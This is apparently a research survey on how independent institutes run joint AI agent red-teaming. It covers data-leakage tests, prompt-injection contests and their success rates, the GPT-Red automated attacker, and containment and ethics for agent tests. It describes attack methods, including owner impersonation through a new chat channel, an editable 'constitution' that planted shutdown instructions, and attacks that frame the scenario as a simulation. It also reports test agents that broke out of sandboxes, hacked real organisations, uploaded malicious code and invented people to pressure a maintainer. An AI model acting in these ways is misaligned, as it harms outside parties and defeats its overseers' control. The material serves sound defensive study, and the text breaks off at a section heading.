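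In the first round, the Singaporean and Korean institutes got very different scores for the same models. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) covers 660 runs of 11 scenarios on three models. Each scenario had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the task correctly and some for handling data safely. The best model met every criterion in 39% of runs in Singapore's pipeline and 8% in Korea's. Both pipelines ranked the models in the same order, and the institutes attributed the gap to differences in set-up and scaffolding.

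The Singaporean and Korean institutes refined the tests and ran a second round with larger models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. Each institute contributed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve ten times with each agent model. They used the same three agent models, the same criteria and the same fourth model, which acted as both simulated user and judge. Other parts of the setup could differ. In Singapore's pipeline the agent and the simulated user took turns in a conversation, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore stopped runs after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Some of Korea's tools connected to live services, while Singapore used imitations or local copies.

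The table shows how many runs, out of 60, met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore's six | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore's six | C | 14 | 16 |
| Korea's six | A | 12 | 12 |
| Korea's six | B | 20 | 19 |
| Korea's six | C | 10 | 11 |

Baek and colleagues stress how much the scores varied and how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built pipelines. The counts look more encouraging, since the two pipelines' results are within two runs of each other in five of the six pairs. These counts treat 17 runs that Singapore's pipeline cut off as failures, whereas the published percentages leave them out. The sixth pair is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the model did the whole task correctly in 35 runs in Singapore's pipeline but only 21 in Korea's.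 Its safety results were nearly identical, with every safety criterion met in 60 of 60 runs in one pipeline and 59 of 60 in the other.

Similar totals can hide differences between the pipelines. On Korea's scenarios, Model C met 90% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 74% in Korea's. The most accurate model on those scenarios also differed between the two pipelines. A buyer asking which agent handles data most safely would have received the same answer from either institute, but the institutes might have recommended different agents for getting the work done.

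It isn't clear why the institutes' results matched so much better in the second round than in the first. They had improved the scenarios and the tools, but they had also switched to stronger models, which may cope better with quirks in a pipeline. The results were not fully independent either, because both pipelines used the same model to simulate the user and to judge the runs. In about 5% of Singapore's runs this model, playing the user, mistakenly began to act like an assistant, and in one flight-booking run it invented a confirmation number for a reservation that the agent had been unable to verify.

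### Why untested criteria have to be counted

An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. So when an agent had not reached the step where it could fail a safety criterion, Singapore and Korea marked that criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. They also reported how often they marked criteria this way, which proved essential.

In Korea's first-round runs, Model B met 59.5% of the applicable safety criteria and Model C met 59.6%, but Model C's score was based on only 47 judgments, compared with 365 for Model B. Model C did only 7% of what the tasks required and never reached the risky step for 82% of the safety criteria, compared with 18% for Model B. If the institutes had counted untested criteria as passes, Model C would have scored about 93% and ranked as the safest of the three models.

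In the second round, the share of untested criteria was at most 3% in Singapore's pipeline but ranged from 5% to 19% in Korea's. Comparing only the safety scores would have hidden this difference. Judge models can also mistake an untested criterion for safe behavior. One agent had to summarize a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge model's assessment described this as an "effective protective measure", while the human reviewer marked the criterion as untested.

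The same applies to attacks. An agent that crashes before opening a malicious email hasn't resisted the attack. Each site in a joint study should report how many attempts succeeded, how many the agent resisted, and how many never reached it.

The judge model and human reviewers agreed much more often in the second round than in the first. In the first round, they agreed on 82% of safety verdicts at both institutes. In the second, they agreed on 99.3% of all criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues credit narrow, factual criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). But the first round had used such criteria too, so better wording or more capable agents may explain part of the improvement.

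High agreement on single criteria can also overstate agreement on whole runs. Singapore's reviewers disagreed with the judge on only 3 of 408 criteria, but a single disputed criterion can change whether a run counts as fully safe, so agreement on whole runs was lower, at 33 of 36 (91.7%).

### What to fix, log and vary

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), put some of these lessons into its first guide to good practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) distinguishes between producing a model's output and scoring it. Scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts and other settings for producing the output can differ if the goal is to measure each model's best performance. The guide does not cover red-teaming or agent tests, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

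The table below extends this division to joint red-teaming, using the evidence from the exercises.

| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria, judge model and its instructions | Fix | Judge errors differ by language and type of task |
| Software that extracts answers | Fix | It helped cause the gap in the pilot's math scores |
| Rules for untested and cut-off runs | Fix | They can change which model looks safest |
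| Token and step limits | Fix above the point where more stops helping, and log every run that hits them | A low limit can look like a weak agent or a weak attack |
| Model version and provider | Fix if possible, otherwise log | Providers may serve the same model in different forms |
| Simulated user | Fix its instructions and log its messages | It can invent facts or take over the agent's job |
| Code version, exact prompts and full transcripts | Log | The pilot teams needed code and logs to explain their gap |
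| Changes made in translation | Log | A mismatch between task and tool can look like an agent's failure |
| Temperature and related settings | Fix in the main study, vary in a smaller one | Models respond differently |
| Effort spent on prompts or attacks | Vary on purpose, with equal budgets at each level | It moved the pilot's reading scores by 9 points |
| Scaffold or whole pipeline | Vary at some sites | A finding that survives rebuilding is more general |

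Specifying a setting does not guarantee that it is the same in practice. NAAIMES warns that a provider may run a compressed version of a model or let it handle less text at a time, and that output can vary even at a temperature of zero. It recommends running a few test items first to check that the results roughly match published scores.

The guide also advises testers to tune their prompts on roughly 70% to 80% of the items and report results on the rest. Red teams in a joint study should likewise score their attacks on scenarios they didn't use for tuning, as CAISI and its British counterpart did. Otherwise, the site that tunes longest on the scored scenarios will report the highest success rate, even if its attacks work nowhere else.

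The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

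## What do open attack contests measure?

In the government institutes' joint test of agents, the testers wrote their planted instructions in advance and did not adapt them to the agents. In open contests, by contrast, hundreds of people attack the same agents for prizes and keep changing their attacks until something works. This makes contests very good at showing that successful attacks exist. Their success rates are a decent way to compare models, but those rates can change fourfold depending on what is counted.

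### How a contest works

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests on an online platform called the Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes one from late 2025. The organizers write the scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant controls the text of one marketing email in the inbox. The contestant tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The contestant sees the whole conversation so far, writes the text, reads the agent's response and tries again.

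Contestants don't know which model they are attacking. The platform gives each person a different set of random names for the models and lists the names alphabetically, so the model at the top, which is also the default, is effectively random. Without the random names, most people would probably attack whichever famous model came first.

Organizers release scenarios in waves. The late-2025 contest had a pilot wave of four scenarios, which the published success rates exclude, and two main waves with 37. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, held in spring 2025, added scenarios every week for four weeks. Organizers sometimes add models partway through too, which makes the models harder to compare because attackers have had time to practice before the later ones arrive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the spring contest, warns that this may have inflated the success rate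 against OpenAI's o3, which was added late.

Judging is mostly automatic. In the late-2025 contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a judge model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. Most scenarios used both checks. The organizers based the judge's pass mark on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. In the spring contest, AI judges ruled first, and contestants could appeal to human experts. UK AISI handled all the appeals, according to Gray Swan (2025).

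Contestants work on what the prizes reward. The spring contest rewarded the number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. It also had prizes for first-timers and for finding harmless requests that the agents refused. The top five contestants tied at 924 unique breaks, and speed decided their ranking. The tie suggests that they had run out of combinations to break, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much further they could have gone.

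### What the two contests found

| | Spring 2025 contest | Late-2025 contest (published in March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Breaks | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Breaks divided by attempts | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Range across models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

In the spring contest, attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, at about one break per 68 attempts, and most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at about one per 15. In the late-2025 contest, contestants needed about 200 attempts per break for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The spring contestants broke every model in every scenario. In the main waves of the later contest, contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios but Opus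 4.5 in only 13.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across the 13 models in the late-2025 contest, the correlation between attack success and scores on a hard science test was −0.31, which chance could easily produce with so few models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K2, although the two models had similar science scores. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

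Newer models have replaced the ones in both contests, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. Gray Swan launched a larger contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that it offered $300,000 in prizes and released new scenarios each week until November 2. No results appear to be public as of early December.

### Attempts, submissions and breaks

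The late-2025 contest distinguished between an attempt, in which a contestant tried an attack and saw the agent's response, and a submission, in which the contestant asked for a verdict. Contestants made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 breaks were 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Because contestants saw the agent's response before submitting, the higher figure partly measures how well they could predict the judges' verdicts.

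The spring contest also has two success rates. Gray Swan's own table divides breaks by chats, which gives 3.5% overall. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an overall rate of 12.7% and describes its rates as successes per user session. The most likely explanation is that the paper used a smaller denominator, perhaps something close to submissions. A reader who compared 12.7% from the first contest with 3.2% from the second would conclude that agents had become four times as secure. Counting breaks per attempt in both contests, the rate barely moved. (Even that comparison is weak, because the models, scenarios and judging rules all changed.)

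Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a break. In most of the late-2025 scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the second figure was about 24% and the headline rate about 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The two models' rates therefore differ by a factor of 17 when a break requires concealment, but only by a factor of about 8 when it doesn't. A company worried about stolen data would probably want to count every harmful action, including those the agent doesn't hide.

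### Who attacks, and what they know

Contestants can choose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort is uneven. Most models in the late-2025 contest had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not succeed more often on the models with more attackers. Successful attacks also accumulated at a fairly steady rate for each model. Dziemian and colleagues take this as evidence that the ranking reflects how robust the models are rather than how much effort went into attacking them.

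This is reasonable for the ranking, but the exact rates depend on the mix of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in scenarios where the agent operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time in scenarios where it called tools directly. Three other models could not read images, so they were not tested on the screenshot scenarios. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

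A few people did most of the work. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and breaks. That works out to about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. (This clustering also makes the usual error margins too narrow, because they treat every attempt as independent.)

The most reusable attacks came from even fewer people. After the contest, the researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios and found five. A single person had written all the attacks in each of the four groups with the widest reach. One group, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Breaks rose sharply for two of the models around the time contestants discovered attacks of this kind. Some models might have looked noticeably more secure if a handful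 of people had not taken part.

Contestants also knew more than most real attackers do. They saw the conversation and some of the agent's tools, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organizers asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally add protection. But contestants could plant only one piece of text and could not build up an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to one-turn attacks of this kind. That is reasonable given how much the contestants knew, but it ignores differences in skill. An automated attacker from OpenAI later did far better on scenarios from the same contest.

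When attackers know much less, they can all fail, as they did in an informal contest in 2026. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the contest, which invited the public to email Irarrázaval's agent and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. At the rate contestants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 breaks.

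Several things may explain the difference. The agent ran on a newer model, Opus 4.6, and had instructions not to reply to emails, so attackers usually got no feedback. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. When it processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval had to switch to processing each email separately. He came away less worried about such attacks. The programmer Willison (2026) responded that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and he still advises against using agents where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

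### Breaks that fail the second time

The organizers of the late-2025 contest judged each attack once. They later reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. At least half of the attacks that had broken Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model, and rates were similar for several weaker models. But many attacks failed when rerun against the same model in the same scenario.

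This is to be expected when a model's output is partly random and people keep only the attacks that worked. Suppose contestants try 100 weak attacks that each work 10% of the time and 10 strong ones that each work 90% of the time. They will get about 19 breaks, 10 from the weak attacks and 9 from the strong ones. The weak attacks make up about half of the collection because contestants tried so many of them. If they rerun all 19, only about 9 will succeed again.

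The original breaks still show that the attacks can work, but a count of breaks mixes flukes with attacks that a criminal could rely on. Running each successful attack five or ten more times would separate them, and would cost little compared with the contest itself. It would also make other teams less likely to wrongly dismiss a finding. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single rerun, but only about a 3% chance of failing five in a row.

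### Why attacks transfer from strong models to weak ones

The organizers also ran the 2,679 attacks against all the other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think this is because an attack has to exploit a fairly general weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models.

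The explanation is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the main scenarios, presumably the easier ones, where even ordinary attacks would transfer well. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenario would remove this problem. The collection also contains only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5, compared with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants often adapted an attack from one model to another, so it isn't always clear which model an attack was developed for.

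Still, the spring contest showed the same asymmetry with different models and scenarios. It also showed that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. CAISI, which helped analyze the late-2025 data, also highlights the one-way transfer.

This suggests that a joint study should have its best attackers start with the most robust model, then replay their attacks on the others. A site that can test only a weak open model will learn little about the strong ones. A low transfer rate is also only weak evidence that a model is robust. Only 2.5% of the collected attacks worked on Opus 4.5, but contestants had developed nearly all of them on other models.

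Some attacks also transfer between kinds of work. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. The organizers grouped 1,433 winning attacks and found that many were not specific to one field. For example, the trick that got a fake executive approval past an expense agent also made a supply agent order 50 times too much. But the best strategies in Gray Swan's contest differed considerably between coding agents and agents that used other tools, so testing an agent in one job is not enough to clear it for another.

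### Recruiting beyond the experts

Some organizers have tried to recruit people who would never enter a hacking contest. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three such exercises from late 2024. The exercises mostly tested chatbots and office software, not agents, but their organizers faced the same problem of finding suitable attackers.

The first was part of ARIA, a pilot program run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three models misbehave in everyday situations, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice or a film guide to reveal spoilers. The second ran for three days at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The organizers drew its red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in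 the NIST pilot and had them attack systems from four developers. In the third, Singapore's digital regulator tested models for cultural bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries and their languages.

Kennedy and colleagues recruited broadly mainly because in-house teams tend to look for kinds of harm developers have already listed, and often lack people who know the places where a system will be used. Participants at CAMLIS also had to judge whether a standard list of AI risks was useful for finding problems. The organizers consider such lists too general to apply directly because what counts as harmful depends on local norms. The Singapore exercise produced data for new tests in the region's languages.

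The case for inviting diverse recruits is stronger than the evidence that they find more. Kennedy and colleagues report few results, and they describe no comparison in which an ordinary expert team tested the same systems as the recruits in any of the three exercises. Choosing the CAMLIS team by score may also have reduced the diversity created by open enrollment, although the organizers say the team still came from a broad range of backgrounds. Singapore's later exercise with 14 institutes, which compared attacks in English and regional languages, is better evidence.

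Instructions can undo the benefits of broad recruitment, because even 457 people will mostly find spoilers if an organizer asks them to look for spoilers. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions.

It is harder to recruit red-teamers for agents than for chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team frontier models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants mostly had to talk chatbots into breaking their rules, and the best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Now they may have to plant text on a website or images in a forum and set up a realistic test environment, which takes more technical skill. The Arena's online community has stayed at around 15,000 people, but Fredrikson says keeping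 them engaged has taken a lot of work.

Fredrikson is in a good position to know, but he also sells red-teaming and had a relaunch to promote. The contests' numbers don't settle the question, because participation and prize money both fell between the two contests, from almost 2,000 people to 464 and from $171,800 to $40,000. Fredrikson also thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent at red-teaming fairly quickly, and the new Arena offers beginner challenges and training certificates.

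### People against automated attackers

If skilled people are scarce, software could do some of the attacking. In July 2026, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. It learned by playing against a group of defending models that trained at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI spent roughly as much computing power on this training as on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models.

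OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, with its older model GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The 13% figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that contestants broke as a group. Gray Swan's collection contains 109 attacks that broke GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so contestants must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third. Both GPT-Red and the contestants could test attacks on the target repeatedly, but GPT-Red got a judge's feedback on each try, while contestants had to ask for a verdict. GPT-Red still looks much stronger than the human contestants, but by a smaller margin than the gap between the two percentages.

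GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the human attacks with a single try and no access to the target, and it did much better once it could test its attacks. This result is more useful to other institutions than GPT-Red's, because any of them can have a general-purpose model test attacks repeatedly against a target. GPT-Red is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't use or check it.

Automated attackers can also keep a test from going stale. When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the contest on its newer model GPT-5.6, none of them worked, apart from one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. GPT-Red, which could invent new attacks, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. Replaying old attacks would have given the model a perfect score. Even the 4% may be too low as an estimate of what a strong attacker could do, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's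 attacks and another attacker might find different weaknesses. (OpenAI's test left out the other safeguards around its models, which pushes the other way.)

Automated attackers, like human teams, can keep repeating similar attacks. In early experiments with a single defender, OpenAI's attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, and training against many defenders helped. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that most automated attackers are designed to succeed often with few queries, without explicitly aiming for variety, and that those trained by reinforcement learning often need tens of thousands of queries to work well. A joint study that used the same automated attacker at every site would collect many attempts, but only of the kinds that attacker produces.

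People may still be better at deciding what to attack. In the contest scenarios, someone had already chosen the agent, where the malicious text would go and the forbidden outcome. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not show that GPT-Red is better than humans in general, since people may find kinds of attack or situations that it did not explore. Nobody seems to have run a fairer test that gives people and software the same agent, the same budget and no list of forbidden outcomes.

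The comparison is also getting harder to make because human contestants already use AI. In an interview with Gray Swan, one contestant said he had not written a successful 4,225-word attack by hand, but had asked Claude to write a fake set of system instructions for him. Future contests should ask entrants to record this kind of help, or the "human" success rate will increasingly depend on which models the contestants use.

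## How realistic can a test be without letting an agent do harm?

Gray Swan's contestants attacked agents in simulated settings, and Singapore's institute ran many of its office tasks on imitation services. Imitations are safe, since a fake inbox can't email a stranger, and testers can reset them to the same state before every attempt. But a fake service has only the features its builders thought of, and the agent may notice that it is fake. Live services avoid both problems, but testing on them risks harming people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems during tests or training.

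### Agents that misjudge what is real

An agent that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a low failure rate hard to trust. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation.

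Agents also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test. In some of Anthropic's hacking tests, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left its machines online. Claude assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise and broke into them, as Willison (2026) recounts. Google's Gemini got into three real companies in similar tests, and Google says the model stopped in each case once it determined the company was real.

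If Google is right, an agent's assumptions about its surroundings affect how much harm it does. A joint study should therefore either hold constant or deliberately vary statements such as "this is a simulation". Sites could randomly include or omit the statement in runs of the same closed scenario and compare the results. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested takes less work, but an agent may recognize a test without mentioning it.

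### Two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, the exploratory study from February 2026, was more realistic than most tests. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps, a memory and a command line. Four agents used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines, away from anyone's personal files, but had real email accounts and access to private servers on the chat service Discord. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

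Each agent had an owner who set up and controlled it. Twenty researchers tested the agents for two weeks. Most of the eleven resulting case studies describe failures, but the paper also covers several attacks that the agents resisted.

In one case, a researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier exchange, so it accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method.

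In another case, a researcher persuaded the same agent to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to, for example, get other agents to shut down. The agent also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

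The agent refused to follow the holiday instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied, so this figure isn't a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues claim only that such failures can happen, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt.

Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that the agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to channels like Discord. Following this advice would have shut out the impostor. The findings therefore apply to careless deployments, which are probably common, but they don't show how safe the software is when used as intended.

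Much of the useful realism came from the people and from agents that kept their memory from day to day, and neither requires the open internet. A team could reproduce the impostor attack on a local chat server with two channels, and the constitution attack with any shared document. But a local copy could easily miss other failures. One agent wiped its own mail setup and wrongly reported that a secret had been deleted. A fake inbox would expose that failure only if its builders had thought to model the email provider's server separately.

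### Test agents that reached outsiders

In October 2026, agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events, which involved Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, and reports that the agents accessed no private data. The agents were taking part in an alignment evaluation, so containment is a concern for people who test alignment as well as those who test hacking skills.

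UK AISI has published a fuller account of an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

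Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, or about one in five, but that isn't a reliable estimate of the rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. If several institutes give their agents internet access, agents at one site could affect the results at another.

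The institute gives several reasons for the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks they could attack and some that were off limits but, as OpenAI points out, it didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

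Other cases began with an accident. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, invented a company as the target of one scenario and failed to notice that the name matched a real domain. The environment was supposed to be offline but wasn't. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached real organizations. The Record reports that in one of them, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public code library and 15 real systems ran it.

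Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also escaped through Irregular's environments. In a joint study, one mistake in a shared scenario could likewise cause break-ins at several sites as well as wrong results.

The most serious escape involved agents that testers had given no internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorized message board to coordinate the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. ComplexDiscovery argues that escaping a sandbox poses a different problem from misusing granted access. An explicit rule might have restrained UK AISI's agents, but OpenAI's had already broken through a technical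 barrier.

Less dramatic cases may be common. In an October 2026 post in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a volunteer described models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI that tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs. The post doesn't establish that any succeeded.

### Containing agents at many sites

A joint study should give its agents no live internet access by default. UK AISI now expects its testers to justify access each time. Irregular objects that some scenarios are pointless without the internet because real attackers rely on it. That objection is fair for a test of whether an agent can carry out a whole hacking campaign, but it is much weaker for a test of whether a malicious email can hijack an office agent, because the study can supply the email, the inbox and everyone in the address book.

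The agents need local copies of the services they use, and those copies must also be cut off from the outside. OpenAI's agents escaped through a server that fetched packages from the internet. In a comment quoted by Willison, the cryptographer Matthew Green says that agents in separate sandboxes had also left each other instructions in a shared package store. Giving each run its own copy of the store, and deleting it afterwards, would close that channel and keep the runs independent.

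Invented names can also match real domains, and people register new ones all the time, so Irregular now recommends checking the names before every run. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".example" and ".test", that can never belong to a real company, but an agent could easily recognize them as fake. Buying ordinary domains for the scenarios costs little, and they look more natural.

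A closed network also makes the agents easier to monitor. Irregular found its incidents hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in, and because a hacking test fills the logs with suspicious activity even when nothing has gone wrong. If nothing is supposed to leave the local network, any attempt to connect outside it should set off an alarm, whatever the agent is trying to do. The alarm has to go off during the run. UK AISI's general security monitoring picked up its incident on July 28, three days after the behavior began.

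Each run should have a limit on tokens, storage, messages and time. In *Agents of Chaos*, one researcher disabled an email server with about ten large attachments, and an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs that would have run forever. Agents should also have no means of paying for anything. In the test where Claude uploaded the malicious package, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account.

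Every running agent also needs a named person who can stop it without asking anyone's permission. That person will sometimes stop an agent unnecessarily. In *Agents of Chaos*, one owner panicked and took down an agent that seemed stuck in an endless conversation with another agent, when a user had been prompting them every few messages. Losing a few runs this way is acceptable as long as the study records them as interrupted.

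Within about an hour of its alert, UK AISI had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and cut its staff's access to the most capable models. A joint study should be able to do the same at every site, since stopping one may not be enough, and its coordinators should rehearse this before the first real attempt. Ending a run doesn't remove things such as accounts, scheduled tasks and uploaded files, so the procedure also has to include revoking passwords and cleaning up.

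Finally, outsiders need one contact who can answer for the whole study. Companies have been slow to disclose incidents on their own. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over the site to exchange messages. Google learned of Gemini's break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper asked. The public accounts of Irregular's case are still not fully consistent, since Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios.

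The contact should keep a single incident log and have the right to see any site's records. Irregular suggests that organizations agree in advance on how to share transcripts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends looking at the tools an agent used and its written reasoning, which can help investigators find the cause. Sites that don't save the reasoning during a run probably can't recover it later.

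### Ethics review

The usual ethics review can miss the people most at risk. In the United States, federal rules on human subjects protect people about whom researchers gather information, for example by interacting with them. A programmer who receives malicious code from a test agent may not qualify, because the study is about the agent. A similar case arose without AI when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux to see whether it would get through. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on humans, but the maintainers objected and banned contributions from the university in 2021.

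*Agents of Chaos* raises the same issue on a smaller scale. One agent published a post that named six researchers without their consent. After the main two weeks of the study, a researcher posing as that agent's owner told it about a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list. The man shared a name with the villain in the Book of Esther, so the message probably didn't defame a living person. The paper's ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and doesn't mention the people who received the message.

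The reviewers of a joint study should identify who the agents could reach if containment failed, whether or not those people count as research subjects. All sites need to meet the same standard, or the riskiest scenarios will tend to end up where review is weakest, which may be at a company or institute with no ethics board. The reviewers should also decide beforehand who will notify affected people and how quickly. UK AISI had to work this out afterward, when it asked GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to help it reach the users its agents had contacted.

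Some scenarios need a real person, because a simulated one may react too predictably. Researchers can recruit volunteers and tell them that an agent may contact them in the next month, without saying when or about what. The volunteers will be a little more suspicious than people who had no warning, but that is an acceptable tradeoff for having their consent.

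## When do independent teams reach the same verdict?

After a test ends, someone has to read the logs and decide whether the agent failed, and two sites can reach different verdicts on the same log. Social scientists have studied a similar problem through many-analyst studies, which give many teams the same data and the same question. The teams often disagree, partly because they interpret the question differently. Red-teamers can avoid some of this disagreement by defining precisely what counts as a break. But when breaks are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can badly misestimate how often they occur.

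### Same data, different answers

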